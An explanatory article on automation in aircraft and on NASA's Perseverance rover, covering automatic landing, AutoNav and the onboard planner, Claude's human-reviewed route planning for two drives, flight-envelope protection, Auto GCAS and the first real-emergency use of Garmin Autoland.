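The first autopilot was a gyroscopic stabiliser from the American company Sperry, introduced in 1912 according to Travel Radar. A spinning gyroscope resists changes in its orientation, so it gives the autopilot a reference for level flight even in cloud. The US Army Air Corps made an automatic landing in 1937, according to Executive Flyers' *Can Autopilot Land a Plane*. The article dates the first commercial automatic landings to the 1960s and links them with British European Airways.

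Norden writes that a Caravelle made the first "fully-automatic" landing with passengers, at Paris-Orly on 9 January 1969. This account and the British one could both be right if the earlier British landings left part of the work to the pilot. However, Norden was writing for Airbus, a company with French roots, and didn't discuss the British claim.

### Why crews usually land by hand

An airline pilot interviewed by National Geographic (2013) said that more than 99 per cent of airline landings are manual and that he saw only a few automatic ones a year. Another pilot, writing in Air & Space Magazine's *Let George Fly the Plane*, had needed the low-visibility landing system only once, in fog at Los Angeles. Both accounts suggest that automatic landing is rare, but they are personal experiences, not counts by a regulator or an airline. Some automatic landings are made for practice or to keep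 an aircraft certified.

The same pilot writes that most pilots like to land the aircraft themselves. Automatic landings also have a practical drawback. Aircraft near the ILS transmitters can reflect or block the beam, so in fog controllers keep traffic clear of them, which reduces runway capacity. In *How does fog affect a landing?*, an article for the British pilots' union, Landells writes that neither pilots nor airports relish automatic landings. In good weather, controllers don't normally protect the beam, so an automatic landing needs closer monitoring.

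Norden describes an automatic landing without that protection, which the crew of an A340-500 were practising at New York's JFK airport in clear weather. The crosswind was about 22 knots, against a limit of 23, and at 500 feet the aircraft was still 23 knots above its target speed. Another jet took off from the same runway just ahead of it, which may have disturbed the beam. After touchdown the aircraft veered left and hit two runway lights. The crew had pressed the rudder pedal while the autopilot was still engaged, and they disconnected the autopilot three seconds after the wheels first touched. The damage was limited to scraped paint. Norden advises pilots to take over fully and at once rather than try to help the autopilot.

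At Singapore, the crew could see the runway when the beam signal became unreliable at 300 feet. A red warning light came on at about 200 feet, and the crew disconnected the autopilot and landed by hand.

Norden still argues for using automatic landing more often, for example when the crew is tired after a night flight, when the sun is low and straight ahead, or when one pilot has fallen ill. He cites a European airline that recorded 725 automatic landings in three years. The success rate was 99.3 per cent, and none of the five unsuccessful approaches had serious consequences. This is good evidence that the system usually works, but much weaker evidence about dangerous failures, which could be too rare to show up in 725 landings.

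### Landing by camera

Automatic landing depends on ground guidance equipment that many airports don't have. According to European Commission coverage of IMBALS, an EU project on camera-based landing, this equipment is expensive, few airports support it, and nearby mountains make it unusable in some places. A camera on the aircraft could find the runway without it.

Airbus began testing image recognition for automatic flight in June 2018 through its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing (ATTOL) project. Airbus (2020) reported more than 500 test flights, but about 450 of them only gathered video for developing the software. Six flights tested the automatic functions, with five take-offs and landings on each. These 30 take-offs and landings showed that the method could work on a real airliner, but they were too few to show how reliable it would be in rain, glare or snow.

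A second project, DragonFly, began in November 2020. FlightGlobal reports that it extended the work to automatic landing in low visibility, using vision systems and other sensors, and included help with diversions. FlightGlobal credits ATTOL only with an automatic take-off, whereas Airbus credits it with automatic landings too. Airbus (2023) described taxi tests at Toulouse in which the system gave the crew audio alerts about obstacles, helped control speed and guided them to the runway.

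The method was still in research in June 2026. Airbus (2026) called it "far from commercial certification" and said it was meant to give the pilots or the aircraft an additional, independent source of position. A successor project, Optimate, is due to end with an automated gate-to-gate flight on an A350 test aircraft, before Airbus decides whether to turn the work into a product.

Certification will be difficult partly because the existing rules assume radio guidance. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems* (May 2026) has landing criteria specific to ILS and ground-corrected satellite guidance. A camera system would therefore need different evidence, including evidence that its image recognition works on runways and in weather it has not encountered.

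### What the crew still decides

Before departure, the captain and the airline's dispatchers decide whether the flight should go, given the weather, the fuel and any faults on the aircraft. In the air, the crew decides whether to fly around a storm, wait for fog to clear or divert.

The flight management system can do the fuel calculations for a diversion. If an aircraft burns 2,400 kilograms of fuel an hour and has 1,200 kilograms more than it needs to reach another airport safely, it can wait for half an hour. The crew must judge whether fog at the destination is likely to lift in that time, and whether the other airport will still be open and clear when they arrive. Garmin Autoland, an emergency system for smaller aircraft, can choose an airport, but airliner crews make that choice on ordinary flights.

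Pilots also deal with most of the unusual failures. The PARC/CAST group found that pilots handle malfunctions successfully in normal operations, and that the aviation system is designed to rely on them to do so. The group was more worried about failures that no checklist covers, or that a checklist only partly fits, because the crew must then use their own knowledge of the aircraft to work out what has gone wrong. It recommended that airline policies state clearly that pilots remain responsible for the flight path whatever the automation is doing.

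Pilots also handle most communication with air traffic controllers. On today's airliners, a pilot normally listens to the instruction, replies and enters the change, though Optimate includes a virtual assistant meant to interpret controllers' instructions. After a late change of runway, the crew may have to load and check a new route, new heights and a new approach within a few minutes. Even a correct instruction can come too late for the crew to carry it out safely, and the group wanted airlines to encourage pilots to answer "unable" when that happens.

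## Rovers that choose their own route on Mars

Rover drivers cannot exchange messages with a rover within seconds, as a controller can with a pilot, because signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) puts the one-way signal time at roughly 4 to 24 minutes, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. At the average distance of 225 million kilometres, it is 12.5 minutes.

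If a signal takes 20 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, a command to stop reaches the rover at least 40 minutes after it photographs a rock ahead. Perseverance averages about 92 metres an hour when it steers itself, according to *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission* by Verma, Maimone and colleagues, so it would travel about 61 metres in that time. If it stopped after every metre to wait for approval, it would cover about 6 metres in four hours. On 19 June 2025 it drove 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, a record for one Martian day, or sol, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025).

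Planners therefore send instructions for a whole sol, or for three sols over a weekend, and see the result afterwards. They mark waypoints on a map made from orbit, usually no more than 100 metres apart, along with "keep-in" zones where the rover may drive and "keep-out" zones where it may not. The rover's navigation software, AutoNav, then finds a path that meets these constraints.

### How AutoNav picks a path

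AutoNav starts with two pictures of the same ground from cameras mounted side by side. The closer a rock is, the more its position shifts between the two pictures. The distance to the rock is *fB*/*d*, where *f* is the cameras' focal length in pixels, *B* is the gap between them and *d* is the shift in pixels.

If two cameras are 0.4 metres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels (round numbers for illustration), a rock that shifts by 80 pixels between their images is 5 metres away, and one that shifts by 20 pixels is 20 metres away. An error of one pixel in the shift changes the nearer distance by about 6 centimetres and the farther one by about a metre. AutoNav can therefore measure the ground accurately only near the rover, and it has to keep taking new pictures as the rover drives.

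The software repeats this calculation across the picture to build a height map. The first Mars rover, Sojourner, measured 20 points ahead of it in 1997. Perseverance processes 600,000 points each time it images the ground ahead, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026).

AutoNav then compares possible paths across the map. An animation in JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows them as black lines that spread out ahead of the rover and change from moment to moment. Planners of this kind usually score each path, for example by adding a penalty for rough ground to the driving time, and choose the lowest-scoring path that passes every safety check. At the rover's average speed, a detour of 2 metres takes about 80 seconds.

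The safety checks have to allow for slipping. When a wheel turns far enough to roll 1 metre, the rover may move less than 1 metre, especially on a slope. If the slip could be anything from 0 to 40 per cent, the wheel could end up anywhere between 60 centimetres and 1 metre ahead. For each step of nominally 1 metre, AutoNav draws a box around everywhere each wheel might end up. It uses these boxes to check how far a wheel could drop and how much room would remain under the rover's belly, and it also predicts the tilt. More expected slip makes the box bigger and so more likely to include a rock or a hole that fails the check.

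Perseverance plans its route while it drives. A second computer processes the camera images in milliseconds, so the rover can plan its next step during the current one. In September 2024, it drove about 8 per cent slower on average when it chose its own path than when it followed a path chosen on Earth while still tracking its position and mapping the ground. Verma and colleagues write that the team often chooses autonomous driving because the speeds are so similar.

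Eight times a second, the rover also compares its measured tilt with a fixed limit of 25 degrees and stops if the tilt is greater. This check doesn't depend on the map. At its average speed, the rover moves about 3 millimetres between checks.

### Where AutoNav needs help from people

AutoNav detects hazards such as large rocks and steep slopes by their shape. According to NASA's account of an early three-sol drive, it doesn't detect sand, so planners have to mark sandy areas as keep-out zones. A rover can sink where the ground looks smooth. Spirit, an earlier rover, drove into soft soil in 2009 and never got out.

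A rock's visible shape can also be misleading. On two consecutive Martian days in 2023, Perseverance's wheels pushed against rocks while steering and could not finish the turn. The engineers concluded that only a small part of each rock was showing and that the rest was held firmly underground. For a while, they planned fewer turns on the spot.

The largest interruption began on 20 March 2024, when the rover entered ground so rough that AutoNav often could not find a path it rated as safe. The rover then stopped, as its designers intended, but made little progress. For two months it drove only as far as its planners could see in its pictures. It made 35 drives this way, averaging 43 metres a sol, compared with about 130 for the mission's 143 AutoNav drives.

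The hardware was not at fault. The engineers reviewed the cautious settings they had chosen for the flatter ground of the first three years. They raised the maximum tilt AutoNav could plan for from 16 to 20 degrees and reduced the clearance it had to leave under the rover's belly from 25 centimetres to 20. They also proposed nine changes to the software itself.

In August 2024, the rover reached steeper ground as it began to climb the rim of Jezero Crater. Its first two uphill drives stopped early. The team ran thousands of simulated drives and then raised the planning limit again, to 24 degrees. They left the fixed limit at 25 degrees, so the gap between the two had shrunk from 9 degrees to 1. AutoNav stopped reporting that it had no path, but four of five drives then ended early because the rover slipped.

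The team next addressed the problem by storing several slip tables on the rover, each listing how much slip to expect at each angle of tilt. After the rover enters a new region, engineers check how much it has slipped there and choose the table that fits. AutoNav still picks the path, but people decide how cautious it will be and have changed this several times.

Low sunlight also limits the rover's driving. When it's heading towards the Sun, it parks by mid-afternoon because of glare in its cameras, according to Mark Maimone, a JPL engineer quoted in JPL's account of the distance record.

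### How much of the driving is autonomous

JPL usually measures a rover's autonomy by the share of its driving distance on which AutoNav evaluated the ground. NASA's figure of 88 per cent covers Perseverance's first 17.7 kilometres, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy*. The share had passed 90 per cent by October 2026. JPL gives a figure of about 5 per cent for the twin rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

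Evaluating the ground and choosing the path are separate tasks. Verma and colleagues give the distance the rover drove in each driving mode up to September 2024, when it had driven about 30 kilometres.

| Who or what chose the path | What the rover did about hazards | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| AutoNav | Mapped the ground and steered around hazards | 75% |
| People | Mapped the ground and would have stopped before a hazard | 1% |
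| People | Mapped the ground but did not use the map to judge safety | 15% |
| People | Did not map the ground | 9% |

The first three rows add up to the "over 90%" that Verma and colleagues report. By the stricter measure, the rover chose its own way for three-quarters of the distance. That is still a very large change from the earlier rovers, and it better shows how much of the route people have delegated.

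On 11 October 2026, Perseverance broke the record for distance driven on another world. It had driven 45.22 kilometres in about five and a half years, just past the 45.16 kilometres that Opportunity covered between 2004 and 2018. Perseverance had been designed for a mission of no more than 20 kilometres. Curiosity, which landed in 2012 and is still working, had driven 38.07 kilometres.

JPL gives much of the credit to AutoNav. Comparing the rovers can't show how much AutoNav contributed, because they also differed in power supply, terrain and scientific goals. Perseverance has averaged only about 23 metres a sol over the whole mission because it spends many sols parked while it examines or drills rocks.

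### Finding its position, in the air and on the ground

Perseverance first worked out its position from a map during its descent to Mars in February 2021. Its landing system photographed the ground, matched the pictures to an orbital map stored on board and steered towards a safe spot within reach. Engineers call this **terrain-relative navigation**. They had prepared the map and marked its hazards beforehand, but they could not help during the descent because the rover was on the ground before the first signals from its descent reached Earth.

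Planners draw keep-in and keep-out zones on an orbital map, and a moving rover has to know where it is on that map to obey them. As errors in its position estimate add up, the software enlarges the keep-out zones and shrinks the keep-in zones by the amount of the uncertainty.

If the rover has to pass through a corridor 30 metres wide and its position is uncertain by 8.4 metres, the software takes 8.4 metres off each side, leaving about 13 metres. At 15 metres of uncertainty, no usable width remains, and the drive ends even though the ground is clear. According to Universe Today, an attempt at a long drive through a narrow corridor ran into this problem on sol 385.

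Global localisation, the panorama-matching program, can reduce the rover's uncertainty about its position. Its first use left 1.5 metres of uncertainty, and at that level the corridor would widen again, to 27 metres. Verma and colleagues expect such resets to allow drives of more than a kilometre.

A shortage of test equipment caused part of the delay between the program's trial on old pictures in 2023 and its first real use. The team's full-size copy of the rover on Earth was not available while they were writing the new driving software, and later tests revealed two faults. In one, the rover failed to update its stored map's position relative to itself. In the other, a command meant to check that files had arrived intact changed the number used for the check. The engineers got fixes approved within days, but too late for that software release, so the fixes had to wait for the next one.

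### Choosing rocks to study

After an autonomous drive, the rover is in a place that nobody on Earth has seen from the ground, so scientists would normally have to wait for pictures before choosing a rock to examine. A program called AEGIS lets the rover make a first choice by itself. The program searches wide-angle pictures for the kind of target that scientists have specified in advance. These targets are for SuperCam, an instrument that fires a laser at a rock and analyses the light that comes back.

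A poor choice by AEGIS wastes a little time and energy, because SuperCam works from a distance. The robotic arm can do more damage, and people check its work more closely. Before grinding a patch of rock, the rover presses its drill against the surface with a force of 350 newtons, about the weight of 36 kilograms on Earth. After grinding, one of the instruments that examine the patch has to sit 2.55 centimetres from it. Grinding can crack or shift the rock, so the team always looks at new pictures before the instrument is moved into place.

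Automation on Earth accounts for some of the time saved on this work. Operators used to spend hours checking whether the arm could safely reach a target. A program called Target Wizard now does most of the checks in seconds, and the whole job takes two rounds of planning instead of three. Verma and colleagues report that the team completed six abrasions this way between sols 1151 and 1256 without a fault.

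### A schedule that the rover can change

Perseverance also decides when to do most of its work. Until October 2023, it followed a list of commands with fixed times, as all earlier Mars rovers had. The people writing the list had to guess how long each activity would take and how cold the motors would be, so they allowed plenty of extra time. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports a study of the Curiosity rover which found that activities took 28 per cent less time than allowed, on average.

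The rover uses more power awake than its generator supplies, so it has to sleep at times to recharge its battery. It must also warm its motors before using them. If an activity ends early under a fixed schedule, the rover wastes energy by staying awake and idle until the next one.

The On Board Planner took over the schedule on 5 October 2023. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) also gives that date for the start of AI control of the rover. Operators still choose the activities and send up to 100, each with a priority, a range of permitted times and any conditions, such as taking pictures only after a drive has finished. The planner decides when to run each activity, when to start the heaters and when the rover will sleep.

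The planner schedules activities in order of priority. For each one, it looks for a time that meets all the conditions, and it never moves an activity it has already placed. Suppose the top priority is an hour of photography that could start at any time between 10:00 and 13:00, and the next is a drive that has to start at 10:00. If the planner puts the photography at 10:00, it will drop the drive, although both would have fitted.

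JPL accepted this weakness because a more thorough search would take too long on the rover's slow computer, which has other urgent work to do. The designers aimed to keep each round of scheduling under about 30 seconds. Operators know the order in which the planner searches and can write their plans to suit it. Between rounds, a simpler program checks once a second whether the next activity can start early or has to wait.

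The planner counts as AI because it searches for a schedule, but it isn't learned software.

On sols 942 and 947, a safety check stopped the rover from collecting a rock sample. Each time, the planner cancelled the heating and waking time for everything that depended on the sample, which saved about 1,000 watt-hours, or nearly 40 per cent of the battery's charge. The next weekend's plan had enough energy for a successful third attempt and a drive of more than 300 metres. Verma and colleagues estimate that, under the old method, the rover would have needed a sol to recharge, and another failure would have taken up three more rounds of planning.

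Over its first year, the planner saved about 10 per cent of the output of the rover's generator, but roughly half of that was wasted because the battery was already full. The wasted energy was more than twice what the rover used for all its driving that year. According to Verma and colleagues, much of the waste occurred because planners on Earth still cautiously assumed the rover would have less energy than it did.

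### How JPL tested the planner

A planner that can rearrange a rover's day is hard to test because small changes lead to different schedules, and no team can test every combination of them. For example, a motor that is slightly colder than expected delays one activity, which may push another out of its permitted time.

JPL began developing the planner in 2016 and started its main test campaign in October 2021, after the rover had landed. According to *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025), before the tests engineers worked out how the program's running time grows with the number of activities and showed that every part of it must eventually finish. They also replaced one calculation, which searched for an answer by repeated approximation, with a table lookup that always takes the same time.

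The testers then checked the planner's abilities one at a time. In one test described by Parjan and Gaines, activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. Activities D and E could run only if C had finished or was not in the schedule. When the tester deliberately made A fail, the planner correctly dropped C and still ran D and E. This matters for driving, where one failure should not cancel the rest of the day's activities.

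The team tested the planner in increasingly realistic setups. The first ran the planner's real code and simulated everything else. Another also ran the rest of the rover's software, several times faster than real time. Later tests used the same type of computer as the rover's, and the last used a nearly identical rover on Earth. The team also converted real plans from sols 100 to 600 and ran them again with the planner in charge.

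Parjan and Gaines report that the campaign covered 154 requirements and that the team found and resolved 57 anomalies. Several of the serious ones involved heating, which depends on temperatures, on which computer is in control and on whether the rover is asleep. Reich and Chien give later totals of 182 test cases, 59 problem reports and six anomalies in flight. None of the six forced the team to go back to the old method.

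Before the planner took over permanently, the team tested it in three short trials on Mars between May and July 2023. More than 150 staff completed a seven-session training course, according to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025).

The engineers had intended to test the planner under large numbers of randomly varied conditions, but dropped this because they had hundreds of real plans to use instead. Reich and Chien write that random testing would have been critical if the planner had been needed at landing. Real plans are better evidence of how the planner handles ordinary days on Mars, but random testing might have found rare combinations of conditions that the rover had not yet met.

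*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had run more than 400 plans over more than 700 sols, with over 12,000 activities and 20 kilometres of driving. It revised its schedule 16 times a day on average. As of September 2025, the team had returned to the old method only when the Sun came between Earth and Mars, interrupting communication.

Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the planner raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10 per cent. An informal analysis in Chien's 2025 presentation found a smaller gain from optional activities alone, which the rover carries out only if it has energy to spare. Over more than 300 sols, the rover completed 96 per cent of these activities, adding about 7.7 per cent to the planned work. Any productivity figure depends on an estimate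 of what the rover would have done without the planner, because nobody can rerun the same sols without it. The operating record is firmer evidence that the planner is safe enough for this job, because a dangerous mistake with the rover's heating or battery would have been hard to miss.

### The two drives that Claude planned

People had always chosen the waypoints until December 2025, when JPL let a language model do part of the work. The model was Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. It is a vision-language model, which means it can analyse pictures as well as text. Perseverance followed the resulting plans for 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

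The engineers gave Claude data and instructions drawn from years of rover driving. Claude then studied slope data and pictures from HiRISE, a camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples and laid a route between them. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how the model joined 10-metre segments into a path, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. Claude also wrote the commands in the language that rover planners use.

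HiRISE pictures show detail down to about 25 centimetres at best, so a boulder half a metre across covers only about two pixels in each direction. A route planned from these pictures can avoid a boulder field but not every dangerous rock, so the rover still needed AutoNav to detect and avoid hazards in front of it.

Engineers reviewed the route and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. In one place the path ran through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Pictures from the rover, which Claude had not received, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely. Before sending the commands to Mars, the team also ran them through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

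NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows the planned and actual routes for 10 December in one image. Together with Anthropic's account, it makes fairly clear how the work was divided.

| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Opening stretch of the 10 December drive | Human drivers, using pictures from the rover |
| Waypoints for the rest of the route | Claude, using orbital pictures and slope data |
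| Changes to the waypoints, and whether to send the plan | Engineers at JPL |
| Path between waypoints, within the keep-in zones | AutoNav, using the rover's cameras |

Human drivers set the start of the second drive, supplied the knowledge Claude worked from and changed its waypoints. JPL's statement that the model created the route "without the input of human route planners" is therefore true of the first draft at most. Claude was not on board the rover and had no control over it while it moved.

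The correction at the sand ripples is the most informative detail because AutoNav can't recognise sand. If Claude had put a waypoint behind a large rock, AutoNav would probably have found a way around it or stopped. But if the waypoints were wrong about sand, the rover could drive into it unless a person or the simulation caught the mistake. Here the drivers corrected the route using better pictures than the model had.

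Two successful drives are weak evidence of how often the method would succeed. A method that worked only half the time would still have a one in four chance of succeeding on both. The team would need 59 successes without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 95 per cent of such drives succeed. Engineers had also corrected the model's plans before the two drives. To measure the model's own error rate, JPL would have to count the mistakes in the model's drafts, ideally comparing them with drafts by human planners for the same ground.

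Anthropic reports that the engineers expect Claude to halve the time needed to plan a route. This is an estimate relayed by the company that sells the model, not a measured result. It is plausible because drawing waypoints is slow work, but the saving would shrink if people had to check every route as carefully as they checked the first two.

JPL had not described the method as routine by October 2026. Its account of the distance record that month refers to waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth". Vandi Verma, chief engineer for the rover's robotic operations, wrote in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (2026) that the team was exploring the use of generative AI to guide AutoNav.

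## Aircraft systems that can override or replace the pilot

Some aircraft systems have **override authority**, meaning they are permitted to act against or without the person in charge, even though a pilot at the controls can respond at once. Perseverance's drivers, by contrast, cannot intervene during a drive because their commands would arrive too late.

An ordinary autopilot flies only after a pilot switches it on, and the pilot can disconnect it with a button. The other systems in the table can resist a pilot's command or start by themselves, although the pilot can usually still overrule them.

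| System | What sets it off | What it does | Can the pilot overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autopilot | The pilot switches it on | Follows the chosen targets | Yes |
| Airbus flight limits | A command that goes too far | Holds the aircraft at the limit | Not with the stick |
| Boeing flight limits | A command that goes too far | Makes the controls push back | Yes, by using more force |
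| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | A predicted crash into the ground | Rolls upright and pulls up | Yes |
| Garmin Autoland | A button, an inactive pilot or low cabin pressure | Picks an airport and lands | Yes, if a pilot is able to |

### Limits on what a pilot can command

**Envelope protection** keeps an aircraft within the speeds, angles and loads it can safely withstand. The pilot still steers, and the fly-by-wire computers intervene only when a command would take the aircraft past a limit.

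The computers on an Airbus A320 limit its bank angle to 67 degrees, even if the pilot pushes the stick all the way to one side. They also limit the load to 2.5 times the aircraft's weight when the flaps are up. These two limits nearly coincide in a level turn, where the wings have to produce 1/cos *b* times the aircraft's weight and *b* is the angle of bank. That is 1.2 times the weight at 35 degrees, twice at 60 and about 2.6 times at 67.

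Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, such as the 777, have softer limits. Past 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by using more force.

The case for firm limits is clearest when a crew suddenly finds a hillside ahead. The pilot can immediately pull the stick fully back, and the computers will hold the aircraft close to the maximum lift its wings can produce without stalling. Without that protection, the pilot has to judge by feel how hard to pull, risking hitting the hill if the pull is too gentle or stalling if it is too hard.

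Boeing reasons that designers cannot foresee every emergency, so the pilot should have final authority. A pilot about to hit the ground, for example, might reasonably risk damaging the wings to avoid a crash. Certification rules require an airliner's structure to survive 1.5 times its maximum expected load for a few seconds, so an aircraft designed for 2.5 times its weight should hold together at up to 3.75 times, perhaps with damage. Firm limits prevent the pilot from using that extra strength.

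Airbus and Boeing disagree largely about which error is more likely, a pilot pulling too hard or a designer setting a limit too low. Accident figures don't settle the question, because emergencies in which these limits matter are rare and their aircraft differ in many other ways. Both makers' systems also need correct sensor readings. Airbus's computers drop several limits when their sensors disagree, whereas MCAS, the software implicated in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor.

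### Pulling up at the last moment

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can take over the steering for a few seconds. It combines the aircraft's satellite position with a digital map of the terrain, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It predicts the aircraft's path and starts a recovery when "terrain impact is imminent", according to DefenceTalk. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override the recovery, Defence Blog reports.

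An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second. If it pulls up at 40 metres per second squared, about four times the acceleration of gravity, it follows a circle with a radius of *v*²/*a*, or 1,000 metres, and loses another 134 metres before it is level. To leave a margin of 50 metres over flat ground, the computer has to start the recovery at 184 metres, less than two seconds before the aircraft would have crashed. If the aircraft is upside down and takes a second to roll upright, the computer has to start the recovery about 100 metres higher.

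Starting so late is the main way to avoid nuisance activations, in which the system interrupts a pilot who has the situation under control. Fighter pilots dive and fly low on purpose. A fixed trigger height of 500 metres would start this recovery about three seconds sooner and interrupt many of these manoeuvres. By the last moment, a pilot who means to pull up has normally begun to do so. Waiting leaves a smaller margin for errors in the map or the aircraft's position, so testing is important. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one test campaign made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours.

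In May 2016, an F-16 pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. Auto GCAS detected the coming crash and rolled the aircraft upright, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) calls what appears to be the same event the fourth confirmed save.

The latest available count, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. A case with an unconscious pilot is strong evidence that the system prevented a crash, because the pilot could not have pulled up. If the pilot was only distracted, it is less certain that the aircraft would have crashed. The count also leaves out unnecessary activations, so it doesn't measure how well the late trigger prevents them.

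The laboratory also says that three-quarters of F-16 deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents. The F-35 fighter began receiving the system in 2019. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the US Navy would begin installing it on two more types of aircraft.

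### How Garmin Autoland replaces the pilot

Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot after the recovery, while Autoland, made by the American electronics company Garmin, can fly the rest of the trip. The Air Current, an aviation news site, traces the idea for Autoland to a 1999 crash that killed the golfer Payne Stewart and five others. Their Learjet had lost cabin pressure, and its pilots did not answer the radio for nearly four hours before it hit the ground.

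Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a button. The Epic E1000 AX, a small turboprop, has several of these buttons around its cabin (Ryan, 2026, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*). Autoland also starts if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*. A loss of cabin pressure can trigger it too. Garmin's Emergency Descent Mode first brings the aircraft down towards thicker air, and Autoland takes over if that mode stays on.

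Autoland first levels the wings and holds the speed, or climbs if there is high ground nearby. Meanwhile, it chooses an airport based on runway length, terrain, weather and remaining fuel. It receives wind and rain reports by datalink.

Wind can make a runway unsuitable even if it is long enough. A wind of 20 knots pushes the aircraft sideways at 17 knots if it blows at 60 degrees to the runway, but at only 3 knots if it blows at 10 degrees. A slightly more distant airport could therefore be the safer choice. Garmin's engineers found crosswind landings especially hard to program because pilots correct for the wind largely by instinct.

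On the way down, Autoland sends spoken radio messages to controllers and other pilots. Passengers can also talk to controllers through a touchscreen, without using the flight controls. After landing, Autoland keeps the aircraft on the centreline, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines so that rescuers can approach. It cannot abandon a landing and try again, so controllers have to keep the runway clear.

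Airliners that land themselves in fog carry two or three sets of the critical equipment and need suitable guidance at the airport. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that meeting all these requirements would have made Autoland too expensive for many small aircraft. The FAA and its European counterpart accepted a lower standard of reliability because Autoland was only for emergencies. Neither Garmin nor the FAA has said exactly which requirements the regulators relaxed.

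A lower standard can make sense, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a lone pilot collapses once in a million flight hours and the aircraft then always crashes. If Autoland fails in one of every thousand such emergencies, it cuts these crashes to one in a billion flight hours. The calculation assumes that no one else on board can fly the aircraft. It also leaves out activations by mistake, so these must be rare.

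Garmin first landed an aircraft fully automatically with its Autoland system in 2016, and the FAA certified the system in May 2020. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but it had only one recorded use in a real emergency, according to Daleo (2026) in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*.

### The first emergency landing

On 20 December 2025, two pilots took off from Aspen, Colorado, in a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop built in 1984. They had no passengers and were moving the aircraft for its operator, Buffalo River Aviation. As they climbed through 23,000 feet (about 7,000 metres), the cabin suddenly lost pressure.

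The pilots put on their oxygen masks, according to the company's statement in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland then engaged automatically. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and broadcast the aircraft's position, the runway it would use and the words "pilot incapacitation".

Both pilots were conscious and decided to leave Autoland on. The company said they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. It also cited the all-or-nothing design of the Garmin system, which meant that the pilots could not, for example, take back the radio while Autoland kept flying. In another pilot's recording, described by The Air Current, a crew member says they could speak only on the emergency frequency.

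The King Air landed at 2:19 pm, 36 minutes after take-off, according to the times in heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. AOPA, an American pilots' association, reported that both people on board got out by themselves and nobody needed medical treatment. The false message about incapacitation had by then reached the press, and heise online had to correct its story.

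### Who was in command?

Formally, the pilots were in command throughout, because US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. The rules also let that pilot break any rule to the extent an emergency requires. Buffalo River Aviation cited this power to justify the crew's decision and said the pilots had been ready to take over if Autoland malfunctioned.

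The King Air's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies "resulting from pilot incapacitation". King Air Magazine says the system is also meant for other emergencies, but the FAA-approved manual is the better guide to what the rules allowed. The FAA told The Air Current that a partly incapacitated pilot may use Autoland. The crew had not pressed the Autoland button, and their emergency powers probably allowed them to let the landing continue.

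The pilots had let Autoland choose the route and airport and handle most of the radio work. They could still cancel it, but knowing when to do so was harder because the manual described the system only in outline and didn't mention that it could not abandon a landing. A crew that expected it to climb away from a blocked runway might have waited too long to take over.

A crew who have just lost cabin pressure may have good reason to leave the system on. A shortage of oxygen can impair their judgement before they notice it, and they may not be sure how well their masks are working. But if a capable crew would crash in one such emergency out of 100,000 and Autoland in one out of 1,000 (again, invented numbers), leaving it on would be 100 times as dangerous. The right choice depends on how impaired the pilots are and how difficult the conditions are, which are hard to judge from the cockpit and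 even harder to judge from outside.

Anna Dietrich, an aviation policy consultant, told The Air Current that only people, or organisations made up of people, can be accountable. According to the article, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed if the landing had gone wrong, even if nobody had given them the information they needed to supervise the system. That seems a poor way to share responsibility, since Garmin decided what the crew could control and what information they would get in the cockpit. Straub said Garmin had designed Autoland to work with a crew who could do nothing, and was learning from the event.

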